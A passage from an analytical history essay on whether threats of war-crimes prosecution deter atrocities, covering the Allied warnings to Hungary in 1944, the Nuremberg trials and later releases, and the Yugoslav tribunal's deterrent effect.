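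Between 24 March and 7 May, American radio broadcast twenty Hungarian-language addresses to Hungary. Senators, clergymen and Hungarian-Americans threatened trials, asked listeners to preserve evidence and told Christians not to take Jewish property. The Board also used the BBC, Radio Algiers, leaflets and underground pamphlets.

Systematic deportation began anyway on 15 May, fifty-two days after Roosevelt's statement. By 9 July, Adolf Eichmann's SS staff and the Hungarian gendarmerie, the rural police, had sent 147 trains out of the country. Most went to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered about 330,000 people on arrival.

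### What was wrong with the threat

Halász calls the campaign "largely ineffectual" and blames much of this on how the Board ran it. From April its staff had the names of the officials responsible, including Jaross, Endre and Baky, and knew that "finger-pointing broadcasts" would work better, but they seldom used the names. Raoul Wallenberg, the Swedish envoy whom the Board had helped recruit, complained soon after reaching Budapest in July that threats alone were not enough, and that people who helped Jews deserved at least a promise of help later.

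The threat also lacked a clear legal basis, because no precedent in international law treated a government's crimes against its own nationals as war crimes, and most of the people on the trains were Hungarian citizens. The Board learned of this only in August, after five months of threatening punishment that no Allied court yet had a clear right to impose. It then asked the State Department several times, without success, to declare that the United States would treat such acts as war crimes. There is no sign that anyone in Budapest noticed the problem, and the officials who ignored the broadcasts seem to have done so more for plunder than because of legal doubts.

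### How the warnings reached Horthy

Hungarian officials could hear the broadcasts from the start. The deputy foreign minister, Mihály Jungerth-Arnóthy, received foreign radio reports through the national news agency, including thirty or forty a day about the persecution.

Formal messages took longer. Paroz (2026) traces one through the American and Swiss diplomatic archives. The American legation in Bern wrote a warning note on 13 June, and the Swiss government posted it to Budapest the next day. The deportation trains kept running for the twelve days it took to reach the Swiss minister, Maximilian Jaeger, and be delivered on 26 June.

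Other appeals arrived at about the same time. Pope Pius XII telegraphed Horthy on 25 June, and the Swedish minister delivered a message from King Gustav V on 3 July. The Board had asked for the Pope's appeal in a message that Hull sent for delivery to the Vatican, pointing out that the United States had already warned Hungary of the "material consequences" and asking the Pope to speak of the spiritual ones. So the Pope's appeal came partly from the American campaign, though Horthy may well have taken it more seriously than anything he heard from Washington.

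Meanwhile, the news from Auschwitz had become public. Two Slovak Jews, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, had escaped from the camp in April and dictated a detailed report. Copies went to Budapest, where the report probably reached Horthy and several church leaders in the second half of May, and to Switzerland, where hundreds of newspaper items appeared from late June (Baron 2023, *The Auschwitz Report*).

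The most specific threat was in telegrams to London that Elizabeth Wiskemann of the British legation in Bern and Richard Lichtheim of the Jewish Agency in Geneva drafted on 26 June. The telegrams proposed bombing the camp and the Budapest offices of the agencies involved, and listed seventy Hungarians and Germans most responsible for the deportations. According to the historian Martin Gilbert, whom Baron follows, Wiskemann had them sent without code so that Hungarian intelligence would read them. Hungarian intelligence did read them, and took them to Horthy and Sztójay. No Allied government ever adopted the proposals, but the telegrams included the names and addresses that the Board's broadcasts had mostly left out.

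### What Hungarian leaders said at the time

The council of ministers discussed foreign opinion on 21 June. Kodolányi's *19 March 1944* reprints an account of the meeting from a 1947 book by Ernő Munkácsi, a member of Budapest's wartime Jewish Council. Jungerth-Arnóthy told his colleagues that the deportees were going to Auschwitz to be gassed. He argued that Hungary was a small nation and would need "all the friendship and goodwill of the big ones" after the war. The ministers took no effective action. Sztójay later testified that they had agreed on 23 June to ban deportations, but Jaross contradicted him, saying they had only told Endre and Baky to prevent further atrocities.

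Horthy then called a Crown Council, a meeting of ministers that he chaired. Most accounts date it to 26 June, though Munkácsi's editors prefer the 24th. Baron quotes him as saying, "I shall not permit the deportations to bring further shame on the Hungarians!" He demanded an end to the deportation of the Budapest Jews in particular, but nobody carried out his wishes. The German ambassador, Edmund Veesenmayer, had counted 381,661 deportees by 29 June, and the final figure was about 437,400. Some 56,000 people therefore went to Auschwitz after Horthy had supposedly forbidden it.

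On 6 July Sztójay explained to Veesenmayer why the regent was stopping the deportations. He said that Romania and Slovakia had been allowed to keep their Jews, that some rich Hungarian Jews had been allowed to leave for Portugal, and that telegrams, appeals and threats were pouring in. He then told Veesenmayer, in strict confidence, what was in the intercepted telegrams from Bern, including the bombing targets and seventy names. Veesenmayer reported all of it to Berlin.

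This conversation is the best evidence that threats mattered, because Veesenmayer recorded it the same day. But Sztójay had a reason to stress foreign pressure, which was a safer excuse to offer the Germans than a wish to leave the war. He and his colleagues also talked mostly about shame, isolation and bombs. Neither Baron nor Halász quotes a Hungarian leader who spoke of standing trial. Baron's view that the prospect of trial "presumably" occurred to Horthy on 22 June, when he discussed the Auschwitz report with a gendarmerie general, is a reasonable guess.

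### Bombs and gendarmes

On 2 July American aircraft bombed Budapest heavily in daylight, hitting the factories on Csepel Island. Munkácsi considered the raid the "most effective message" because it convinced even hardened sceptics that the Allies were winning.

Some people in the city took the raid for a punishment. Pinhas Freudiger, a leader of the Budapest Jewish community, testified at Eichmann's trial that Roosevelt and the Swedish king had given Horthy an ultimatum that expired on 30 June. According to JTA's *Roosevelt’s Efforts to Save Hungarian Jews Revealed at Eichmann Trial*, he added that on the day after the raid Horthy told Jaeger he had ordered the deportations to stop. The United States almost certainly did not bomb Budapest to enforce a deadline, although the sequence is suggestive. Bunk's *Why the U.S. Bombed Auschwitz, But Didn't Save the Jews* describes a standing American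 policy against using military resources for rescue. Horthy could not have known about that policy, so he may have believed that the bombs and the warnings were connected. Some accounts say that leaflets fell with the bombs, but Baron found no evidence for this and cites research by András Pál Oláh that dates the leaflets considerably later.

Events inside the country also caused alarm that week. Gendarmerie battalions had gathered in Budapest, ostensibly for a flag ceremony. On the night of 28 June, right-wing extremists had tried to kill István Bárczy, a senior official close to Horthy. Lajos Kudar, an intelligence officer in the resistance, got one of the gendarmerie commanders drunk, and the commander boasted that his battalions would take away the Jews "together with their regent" if they had to.

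Late on 5 July Horthy ordered an armoured unit under Colonel Ferenc Koszorús into Budapest, and that night he began summoning the gendarmerie commanders and telling them to withdraw their men from the city. The museum dates his formal order against deportations to 7 July. Deportation trains from the towns around Budapest ran for two more days. László Ferenczy, a gendarmerie officer, later testified in court that the Germans could not have deported the Jews of Budapest by themselves.

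### Weighing the explanations

The threat of trial cannot explain the halt by itself, because it had been in place since March. Roosevelt did not renew it personally, and Baron notes that the warning from Washington in late June repeated the text of 24 March. Something else must have changed by the summer, when the warning that had failed in the spring became part of a successful campaign.

The war is an obvious alternative explanation for Horthy's decision to stop the deportations. The Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, and by early July the Red Army had shattered the centre of the German front in the east. These events made every Allied threat more credible. They also gave Horthy a reason to stop that was unrelated to prosecution, because a government about to ask for an armistice would not want to be seen sending trains to Auschwitz. On 10 July he told General Géza Lakatos, his choice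 for the next prime minister, that Lakatos's first duty would be to get Hungary out of the Axis.

Baron considers the Auschwitz report the major factor. It surely mattered, but perhaps mainly because it informed people other than Horthy. He had probably had a copy for weeks, and records of his meetings with Hitler suggest that he had known since 1943 that the Germans were killing Jews across Europe. In April he could still tell a bishop that the Germans wanted workers, but nobody abroad would accept that excuse once the Swiss papers had printed the story. Roosevelt had threatened those who "knowingly" took part, and after June Horthy could no longer plausibly claim not to know.

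Some sources credit the appeals from the Pope and the Swedish king. The papal nunciature in Budapest reported in mid-July that the Pope's message had made Horthy firmer (document translated by Paul on Pius, 2014), though papal diplomats were not neutral judges of the Pope's influence. Rebecca Erbelding, a historian of the War Refugee Board, calls the Swedish king's appeal a likely cause. But the king's appeal arrived a week after the Crown Council, so it could have strengthened Horthy's resolve but cannot have started his change of mind.

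Horthy had objected to the deportations on 26 June without result, and he sent in tanks only when he thought the gendarmes might come for him. The coup therefore best explains the timing, but not why he had objected in the first place. Most likely, the course of the war and foreign pressure turned him against the deportations in late June, and the threat to his own position made him use force ten days later. It is impossible to say how much of the foreign pressure's effect came from fear of prosecution, but it was probably a small part.

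### The dispute over Horthy

Hungarian historians still disagree about whether Horthy deserves any credit. Jeszenszky (2020), in *The Controversy About 1944 in Hungary and the Escape of Budapest’s Jews*, argues that without Horthy's order and Koszorús's tanks, all the Jews of Budapest would have been in Auschwitz by mid-July. Jeszenszky, a former foreign minister, grants that Horthy bears part of the responsibility for the half million who died. He is replying to Peter Pastor and László Karsai, who question whether Horthy demanded a halt on 26 June and see the rescue story as a way of clearing Horthy's name.

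Veszprémy makes the case against Horthy in *Horthy and the Hungarian Deportations of 1944*. In April Horthy endorsed a German request for 50,000 Jews for "labour". His office received reports of the atrocities in May, and he did almost nothing. According to a document of 23 August, well after the halt, he was ready to let the Germans have the about 60,000 Jewish men in Hungary's unarmed labour service, though that deportation never happened.

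Veszprémy has the stronger argument about Horthy's character, because a man who stopped the trains out of conscience would not have offered 60,000 more victims seven weeks later. This makes the case more useful as evidence about deterrence. If Horthy had privately wanted to save the victims, the warnings might have added nothing. The less he cared about the victims, the more likely it is that some kind of pressure moved him.

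Horthy's defenders can point out that he refused to deport Hungary's Jews in 1942 and 1943, before the German occupation and before Roosevelt had threatened Hungarians. Perhaps he refused when he felt strong enough to, and gave way when German troops were in the capital. If so, the events of June and July 1944 mainly gave him back some freedom of action.

### After the halt

The Hungarian government left open the possibility of resuming deportations. A statement of its policy, reprinted in Souciant's *Making Room for Jews* (2018), described deportation "for work abroad" as "temporarily suspended". The British War Cabinet's *Hungarian Offer to Allow Jews to Leave Hungary* (1944) records that Horthy also began to bargain, offering to let children under ten with foreign visas leave, along with anyone who had a certificate for Palestine, if the Allies could find places for them.

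Lesser officials seem to have started thinking about their own futures. The Dominion's *Treatment of Jews* (1944), a New Zealand newspaper report that credited the Allied warnings with saving hundreds of thousands of lives, cited a neutral diplomat's description in August of Hungarian officials who were suddenly certifying that particular Jews had done special services for the country, to give themselves an alibi. JTA's *International Red Cross Permitted to Aid Jews in Hungary; Will Speed Emigration* reported that neutral correspondents expected Jaross, Endre and Baky to lose their posts because the foreign press had named them too often. Both stories are second-hand, but they are the closest evidence in the Hungarian record of officials worrying about personal blame, and they suggest that the Board should have used its list of names in April.

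Eichmann was not deterred and smuggled further transports out of Hungarian internment camps that summer. The Board got the State Department to send new warnings on 20 September and 6 October, but the second was almost apologetic, conceding that Hungary might be concentrating Jews in labour camps for humanitarian reasons.

On 15 October Horthy announced a ceasefire with the Soviet Union. He had prepared it badly, and within hours the Germans had detained him and threatened his son's life. They put Ferenc Szálasi, leader of the fascist Arrow Cross Party, in power. Arrow Cross militiamen shot Jews into the Danube, and in November Szálasi's government began marching tens of thousands of Jews towards the Austrian border to work for the Germans. Soviet troops found about 119,000 Jews alive in Budapest when they took the city early in 1945.

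### The Polish Home Army

The Allies also warned Germany itself that summer, with a partly similar result. The Home Army, the underground force loyal to the Polish government in London, rose against the Germans in Warsaw on 1 August 1944. In the first week, German units shot captured fighters and massacred tens of thousands of civilians. At the end of August, the British and American governments declared that the Home Army was part of the Polish armed forces, that its members were lawful combatants, and that Germans who took reprisals against them would be held responsible.

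German units kept murdering captured and wounded fighters in parts of the city during September. But when the Home Army surrendered on 2 October, the German commander, Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, agreed to treat its soldiers as prisoners of war, and some 15,000 went into captivity on those terms.

Bach-Zelewski had good military reasons to agree. Fighters who expected to be shot had little reason to surrender, the Red Army was just across the river, and the Poles were holding German prisoners. The Allied statement may have helped by giving him a recognised legal status to offer, but his aim was to end a two-month battle. The Germans made no comparable concession over the city, which they emptied of its people and then systematically destroyed.

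### Why Horthy had more reason to respond

Horthy could take Hungary out of the war by breaking with Germany, as Romania did in August, and hope to stay in office or at least retire safely. Hans Frank, by contrast, had told his colleagues in Poland that they were all on the same list and had to hold together. Horthy's interests by then differed from Germany's, and stopping the deportation trains was one of the few ways he could show it.

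He also expected Hungary to exist after the war and to need the victors' goodwill, as Jungerth-Arnóthy had argued in June. The Nazi leaders faced a demand for unconditional surrender, and nothing they did for the remaining Jews would have changed it.

Horthy also had the power to stop the deportations. The Germans depended on Hungarian gendarmes, who left Budapest when he ordered them out, and he had tanks to back the order. A guard at Majdanek who heeded the Moscow Declaration could at most have avoided taking part himself. It also helped that about 200,000 Jews were still alive in Budapest. If Horthy had waited two more weeks, he might have had no lives left to bargain with.

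Szálasi's government provides a rough check on this. It ruled the same country, had received the same warnings, faced an even more certain defeat and had the power to stop the killing. But Szálasi had committed himself to Hitler and had no hope of a separate peace, and the killing resumed within days.

If this is right, the Allies would have done better to offer Hungary a way out as well as threaten punishment. They never promised it favourable treatment at the peace talks. Halász thinks that such a promise, coupled with threats of punishment, would probably have swayed leading figures in Budapest, who had joined Germany largely to recover lost territory.

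## The trials after the war and how far the promise was kept

The Allies tried most of the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany, but the great majority of people who carried out the regime's murders never faced a court. The United States had released the last of its convicted war criminals by 1958.

### From the warning to a tribunal

In the Moscow Declaration, the three leaders promised to punish the major criminals by joint decision but did not say how. At the Tehran conference four weeks later, Stalin suggested shooting 50,000 German officers, possibly as a joke, and Churchill walked out. But Churchill himself wanted to shoot the most senior Nazis without trial, and his government held that view into the spring of 1945. British officials doubted that trials would work and worried that a court would have to apply retroactive law.

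German officers who remembered the trials after the First World War had reason to discount the Moscow warning in 1943. The Allies had asked Germany to hand over nearly 900 suspects. Germany refused, and in 1921 a German court in Leipzig tried about a dozen men and convicted half of them.

The American government wanted a trial that the world would accept as fair. Stalin also wanted a trial, but with the verdict settled in advance. Heller (2011) records in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law* that John McCloy, a senior official in the American War Department, travelled to London to lobby the British against summary execution. Six years later, McCloy decided which of the convicted men went free.

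On 8 August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union signed the London Agreement. Its attached Charter set up the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg to try the major criminals. The four governments cited the Moscow Declaration in the agreement's preamble and left in place the declaration's promise to return other suspects to the countries where they had committed their crimes (article reproduced by South African History Online). They also preserved the powers of national and occupation courts (DocsTeach, *Allied Agreement for the Prosecution and Punishment of the Major War Criminals*, 1945). That December the Control Council, through which the four powers governed Germany, passed Law No. 10, which let each of them try further suspects in its own zone.

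### How many people the courts reached

Prosecutors indicted 24 men for the main trial. One killed himself beforehand and another was too ill to appear, so the tribunal tried 22, including Martin Bormann, who was missing and in fact already dead. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, reported to President Truman that the tribunal had convicted 19 men and acquitted three, and had imposed 12 death sentences, three life sentences and four terms of 10 to 20 years (Jackson (1946), in *Report on the Nuremberg Trials*). Hermann Göring took poison the night before his execution. The ten men hanged on 16 October 1946 included Hans Frank, who had told his colleagues in 1943 that he was first on Roosevelt's list.

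The Americans then held twelve more trials at Nuremberg, of doctors, judges, industrialists, generals, diplomats and commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews in the Soviet Union. They tried 177 people, convicted 142 and acquitted 35. The judges sentenced 25 people to death, and the Americans executed 12 of them. The US Army tried about 1,600 others before ordinary military courts, most of them at the former Dachau camp. Altogether, the three Western powers convicted about 5,000 people in their zones and elsewhere. They sentenced roughly 800 to death and executed just under 500.

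In some cases, the Allies kept almost literally to their leaders' promise to send suspects back. American authorities extradited about 3,900 people, mostly to France and Poland. Poland received about 1,800 from the western zones, and its courts convicted more than 5,000 Germans. Its Supreme National Tribunal, which heard the most important cases, tried 49 defendants and sentenced 31 of them to death. Poland hanged Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, beside the camp in April 1947. The British handed over Jakob Sporrenberg, who had supervised the Lublin shootings two days after the warning, and Poland hanged him in 1952.

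Other suspects were never sent to the countries where their alleged crimes took place. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the German commander during the Warsaw rising, testified for the prosecution at Nuremberg, and the Americans did not send him to Poland. West German courts eventually imprisoned him for murders of Germans in the 1930s, but nobody tried him for his actions in Warsaw. Telford Taylor, who ran the twelve American trials, had the opposite problem. According to Heller, he wanted to charge General Hans Felber, the military commander in Serbia, but could not get him extradited to Nuremberg.

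Historians commonly estimate that 200,000 or more Germans and Austrians took a direct part in murdering Jews. West German courts convicted fewer than 7,000 people of Nazi crimes in the sixty years after the war. Convictions by the Western Allies and Poland bring the total to about 17,000, equal to at most about 8.5% of the estimated number of perpetrators. The comparison is rough because many of those convictions were for crimes against other victims. It also leaves out East Germany and the Soviet Union, whose tribunals convicted tens of thousands of German prisoners, often after brief hearings on little evidence.

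Counts for particular groups are more reliable. About 8,000 SS men and women served at Auschwitz, and courts in all countries tried roughly a tenth of them. American prosecutors at Nuremberg charged 24 of the approximately 3,000 members of the Einsatzgruppen, partly because the dock had no more seats. Jackson warned Truman in 1946 that "a very large number" of participants remained unpunished, and most of them were never punished.

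### The releases of the 1950s

A prison sentence deters only to the extent that people expect it to be served. According to the bookseller Labyrinth Books' summary of *After Nuremberg*, a history of the releases, 97 of the 142 people convicted in the American trials were freed early.

McCloy became American High Commissioner for Germany in September 1949. He first granted prisoners time off for good conduct, and in 1950 he appointed a three-man board to review the sentences. Heller is scathing about the board's methods. It gave defence lawyers half an hour each and deliberated for fifteen minutes. It never heard from the prosecutors or the judges. In almost every case it read only the judgment, although the records of the Einsatzgruppen trial were in the basement of the building where it met.

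On 31 January 1951 McCloy reduced the sentences of 77 of the 89 prisoners who had petitioned him, by Heller's count. The National WWII Museum's *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and "American Justice"* puts the number at 78. He commuted ten of the fifteen remaining death sentences. He also freed the arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp, whose firm had used slave labour, and returned his property.

McCloy justified the reductions by arguing that some sentences were harsher than others for similar crimes, that some defendants had been subordinates, and that no appeal court had reviewed the cases. These are respectable reasons, but the timing suggests politics mattered more. The Korean War had begun in June 1950, and Western governments now wanted West German troops. Adolf Heusinger and Hans Speidel, two former generals who advised the West German chancellor, told McCloy's liaison officer that if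 the prisoners hanged, "Germany as an armed ally against the East was an illusion." Speidel's brother Wilhelm was serving twenty years because the judges had found him responsible for more than 1,000 illegal executions in Greece. McCloy reduced his sentence to time served.

McCloy gave in only partly. He let five men hang in June 1951, despite death threats against his family and a petition with more than 600,000 signatures. One of the five was Paul Blobel, who had led the unit that dug up mass graves and burned the bodies.

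The best test of the Moscow warning is the case of the SS men who shot nearly 90 American prisoners near Malmedy, Belgium, in December 1944. Most of the crimes tried after the war happened before the Declaration, but these men killed thirteen months after it. An American court at Dachau convicted 73 men and sentenced 43 of them to death. Their lawyer then alleged that interrogators had extracted confessions by force, and several inquiries confirmed that the interrogators had staged mock trials and sometimes used violence. The Americans executed none of the 43. Joachim Peiper, whose unit had carried out the killings, left prison in December 1956. The British also sentenced Field Marshal Albert Kesselring to death, over the shootings at the Ardeatine Caves in March 1944, but released him in 1952.

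The Americans steadily released their remaining prisoners. In October 1953 they still held 431 war criminals. Over the next two years a new board, with German members, recommended parole or clemency for 347 of them, and the army rejected only 14 of these recommendations. In 1957 an American member of the board that replaced it warned that, at the existing pace, the last prisoners might stay until 1985. The board then relaxed its rules. On 9 May 1958 three former Einsatzgruppen officers, all once sentenced to death, left Landsberg prison.

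The sentences from the main Nuremberg trial were much harder to bargain away, because any change required the agreement of all four powers. The Soviet Union, which did not need German goodwill, usually refused. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, served his full twenty years, and Rudolf Hess died in custody in 1987.

American officials had hoped that leniency would show Germans that democratic justice was fair. Taylor predicted in 1951 that German nationalists would treat the commutations as an admission that the trials had been acts of vengeance. Surveys that spring supported his prediction, as most Germans questioned thought the Americans had been lenient because they realised the trials were unjust. In a 1952 poll that Heller cites, only 10% supported the war crimes programme.

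### Punishment without prior law

On the eve of the main trial, the lawyers for all the defendants filed a joint objection based on the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege* ("no crime without law"), which forbids retroactive punishment. In the motion, reproduced by the French history website PHDN, they pointed out that the Control Council itself had just restored this rule in German courts after the Nazis had abandoned it.

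The defense mainly attacked the charge of crimes against peace, which meant planning or waging a war of aggression. They argued, correctly, that before 1945 no state had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it or fixed a penalty, and no court existed to try it.

The judges first replied that the Charter bound them, so they did not strictly need to decide the question, but they answered it anyway. In the judgment, also at PHDN, they called the maxim "in general a principle of justice" and denied that it limited sovereign power. They thought that a man who attacks a neighbouring state in defiance of treaties must know he is doing wrong, and that it would be more unjust to let him go unpunished. They also relied on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and 62 other states had renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact contained no penalties, but the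 judges observed that the Hague Convention of 1907 contained none either, and that military courts had long punished soldiers for breaking its rules on warfare.

The comparison with the Hague rules is weaker than it looks, because armies had been trying soldiers under those rules for decades, whereas no court had ever punished a statesman for starting a war. Germany broke the law when it breached the pact, but that did not obviously make Göring a criminal. Gallant, in *The Principle of Legality in International and Comparative Criminal Law*, hears "a cynical ring" in the argument from justice, since it implies that judges may set justice aside to serve the powers that created their court. At the later trial of Japanese leaders in Tokyo, Judge Radhabinod Pal made that criticism in his dissent. His Dutch colleague Bert Röling agreed that aggression had not been a crime before the war, but thought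 that the rule against retroactive punishment was only a wise policy, which the victors were free not to adopt.

The war crimes charges had a much stronger legal basis. They covered acts such as murdering prisoners, killing hostages and deporting civilians from occupied territory to forced labour. The Hague Convention and the Geneva Convention of 1929 already prohibited these acts, and the judges held that their criminality was "too well settled to admit of argument". The defence still had a technical objection, because the Hague rules applied only if every country in the war had signed them, and several had not. The judges answered that by 1939 all civilised nations accepted the rules as customary law.

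Crimes against humanity fell somewhere between the two. The Charter defined them to include murder, extermination, enslavement and deportation of any civilian population, whether or not local law permitted these acts. This closed the legal gap that had troubled the War Refugee Board over Hungary's treatment of its own citizens. The category was new in international law, but murder was already a crime in every country concerned. The four governments kept the category narrow by requiring a connection with the war, because the Soviet and American governments did not want foreigners judging how they treated their own people. The tribunal convicted nobody for persecuting German Jews before 1939.

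The objection that the charges were retroactive was therefore strong against aggression, arguable against crimes against humanity and weak against war crimes. Sentences were generally harsher where the objection was weaker. Everyone the tribunal sentenced to death had been convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Hess, the only defendant convicted solely on the charges concerning aggression, received a life sentence. Heller thinks that two convictions in the later American trials, for taking part in the invasions of Austria and Czechoslovakia, "almost certainly violated" the rule against retroactive punishment.

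### What the 1943 warning added in court

The judges in the American trial of Nazi jurists, known as the Justice Case, relied on the Moscow Declaration. They held that no one who knowingly committed such acts could claim not to know that he would have to answer for them, because the states at war with Germany had issued a solemn warning, giving notice "by the only means available in international affairs" (Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*).

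The Moscow Declaration is a good answer to a defendant who says that nobody warned him, but a declaration by three leaders is not a statute and could not make his act a crime. Most perpetrators had committed ordinary murder under the laws of the liberated countries, and the Declaration only announced that someone would prosecute it. Like the tax letters, it promised to enforce existing law, but enforcement was much less certain.

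In the Moscow warning, the three leaders threatened those responsible for "atrocities, massacres, and executions" but did not mention starting a war. The warning also came too late to deter the invasions for which the tribunal convicted Germany's leaders, since Germany had already launched them by November 1943. *The Nuremberg Trial and International Law* (1947) cites a British government statement from August 1942 that courts trying war criminals should apply existing law and that nobody should enact a special law for the purpose. A German lawyer who had followed the Allied statements closely could have concluded that his government's leaders would face no new charges.

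The Control Council made the Declaration an integral part of Law No. 10, but only in December 1945, after the killing had ended. The law also used the Declaration's phrase about those who had "a consenting part" in atrocities.

### The victors' own crimes

The Charter let the tribunal try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries. A Soviet judge helped try Germans for aggression, although the Soviet Union had divided Poland with Germany and attacked Finland in 1939. Soviet prosecutors charged the defendants with the murders at Katyn, which the Soviet secret police had committed, and the judges left Katyn out of their verdict without explanation. Nobody at Nuremberg examined the Allied bombing of German cities. Britain and the United States prosecuted some of their own soldiers in their own courts, but probably for only a small proportion of the crimes their soldiers committed.

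Some Americans objected too. Chief Justice Harlan Stone called the main trial a "high-grade lynching party". Charles Wennstrum, who had presided over one of the twelve American trials, told the *Chicago Tribune* in 1948 that those trials were victors' justice. Heller describes how German critics seized on the interview.

Admiral Karl Dönitz had waged unrestricted submarine warfare, but the judges said they would not base his sentence on those breaches because British and American submarines had done much the same.

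Trying only the losing side weakens the trials as a warning, though it made Frank and Höss no less guilty. A murderer has no right to go free because another murderer did. But a commander who sees that courts try only the losers has a reason to avoid losing, and may fight harder and more brutally to do so. Jackson told Truman that the standards applied to the Germans would condemn "any nation that is faithless to them", but the four governments that set those standards created no court that could apply them to their own leaders.

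### Could the promise have deterred the people warned in 1943?

A guard in 1944 could respond only to the punishment he expected, so a court's decisions in 1946 could not influence him. The later record shows what punishment he would have expected if he had predicted correctly, which depended heavily on his rank.

A member of Hitler's inner circle should have expected to die. Frank expected something like that, but he already thought himself condemned, and he carried on.

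An ordinary SS guard at Auschwitz, by contrast, had about a one-in-ten chance of standing trial. If everyone tried was convicted and served five years on average, an invented but not unreasonable figure, his expected penalty was six months in prison for taking part in the murder of about a million people. He also risked death at the front if he asked for a transfer. A guard who assumed in 1943 that he would get away with it was probably right, and even perfect knowledge of the future might not have deterred him.

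The Hungarian cases give a stronger reason to heed a warning. In 1946 Hungarian courts condemned Döme Sztójay, Andor Jaross, László Endre and László Baky, the officials most responsible for the deportations, and all four were executed. Horthy, who had stopped the trains, never stood trial. Yugoslavia wanted him for a massacre in 1942, but the Americans did not hand him over, and he died in Portugal in 1957. If the officials in Budapest had foreseen these outcomes in May 1944, some of them would surely have acted differently. But Horthy's freedom was not simply a reward for stopping the trains, because his usefulness as a witness and the Allies' lack of interest in trying him also helped.

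### Did the trials make later warnings more believable?

The prosecutors hoped that the trials would deter future crimes. Jackson wrote that nobody could now fail to know that the Nuremberg principles were "law and law with a sanction". But he said it would be extravagant to claim that trials could make aggression or persecution impossible, any more than federal laws had made federal crime impossible. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, hoped that the precedents would help to prevent another world war. Even the army committee that proposed reducing sentences in 1949 wanted the remaining penalties to be severe enough "to deter future would-be violators of the rules of warfare". None of them had evidence that the trials would deter anyone, and in the 1940s they could hardly have had any.

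The trials did fix the legal weakness of the earlier threats. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg Charter and judgment. Cassese, an international judge, doubts that all of them were already law at the time, but thinks the resolution did much to make them so (*Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*). Two years later the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibited punishment for acts that were not crimes "under national or international law" when committed (quoted in Open Casebook, *The principle of legality*). Anyone who committed crimes against humanity after that could no longer plausibly argue in defence that the law did not recognise the offence, or that his own country had permitted it.

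Potential perpetrators also had reasons other than legality to doubt a threat of prosecution. The Allies could try Frank because they had destroyed his government, occupied his country and captured its archives, and few later governments that threatened prosecution would have that much power. After the early releases from Landsberg, a future perpetrator could also reasonably expect the victors to lose interest within about ten years and release him, particularly if they came to need his country as an ally.

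The United Nations was also slow to provide a court. Its legal commission drafted a code of international crimes by 1954, but the General Assembly postponed it because governments could not agree on a definition of aggression. The commission did not finish a new version until 1996. No international court tried anyone for these crimes between the Tokyo judgment of 1948 and the 1990s. During that time, a government that threatened foreign leaders with prosecution could cite Nuremberg as a precedent, but there was no standing international court to try them.

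## The Yugoslav tribunal and the International Criminal Court

On 25 May 1993, during the Bosnian war, the United Nations Security Council created a tribunal in The Hague to try people for serious crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Unlike the Nuremberg prosecutors, who had begun work after Germany surrendered, the tribunal could charge men who were still fighting, and its founders hoped this would restrain them. The tribunal had existed for two years when Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995.

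In 2002 the permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) extended a similar warning to every country that had joined it. Both warnings are easier to test than the Moscow Declaration because they have applied to many armed groups over many years. Researchers can compare governments that joined the ICC with those that did not, and can count killings before and after an arrest warrant.

### A tribunal without police

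British and American leaders gave the tribunal only reluctant support during the Bosnian war, according to a paper for ECFR, a European foreign-policy institute. Even after endorsing it in public, they worried that prosecutions would get in the way of a settlement. The tribunal had no police and depended on foreign soldiers to make arrests.

In The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020), Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe from 1997, describes the effect of arresting men the tribunal had indicted. The United States sent troops to Bosnia only after the fighting had ended, and had already decided that they would not hunt for indicted men. That policy changed in the summer of 1997. Until then, mid-level Serb commanders had assumed that NATO would leave them alone. Clark says "everything changed" once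 the arrests began.

Senior leaders had known about the tribunal much earlier. Clark recalls that Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, would order General Ratko Mladić to clear out a village without violating international law. Karadžić had evidently heard the warning, and it affected how he worded his orders.

The tribunal first charged Karadžić and Mladić on 25 July 1995, two weeks after Srebrenica fell. Serbian authorities arrested Karadžić in 2008 and Mladić in 2011, and by the end of 2011 none of the 161 people the tribunal had indicted was still at large. An indicted man therefore had almost no chance of hiding for good. But nobody in Bosnia could have known this in 1995, and the perpetrators at Srebrenica acted on the risk they perceived.

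### When the tribunal restrained armed groups

Jacqueline McAllister, an American political scientist, studied how 14 armed groups in the Yugoslav wars treated civilians, using documents from the time and hundreds of interviews. According to her abstract in Women Also Know Stuff's *Jacqueline McAllister*, the tribunal deterred violence only when three conditions were all met: the tribunal had enough support from states to pursue suspects, the armed group relied on liberal supporters for its main war aims, and the group's leaders controlled their troops.

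She explains in the podcast why support for the prosecutors was not enough. Fighters may not know about the threat, or may gain so much from expelling civilians that they accept the risk. A group that depends on liberal governments or donors has more to lose, because it can lose the help it needs to win if it commits an atrocity. Horthy was in a similar position in 1944, when he wanted the Allies' goodwill. A leader who decides to comply must also be able to make his men obey.

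McAllister found no deterrent effect in Croatia and Bosnia, because no one was making arrests during the fighting and combatants did not expect the tribunal to reach them. Deterrence also failed in the Kosovo war of 1998 and 1999, even though NATO was by then seizing suspects in Bosnia. Serb veterans told her they had felt safe as long as they stayed inside what remained of Yugoslavia, where NATO had no troops.

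McAllister's example of successful deterrence is Macedonia, where ethnic Albanian rebels of the National Liberation Army fought the government in 2001. The tribunal's staff were in the country early and had NATO's support. During the conflict, Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, to the tribunal. McAllister believes that fear of war crimes charges kept some combatants from doing things they would otherwise have done.

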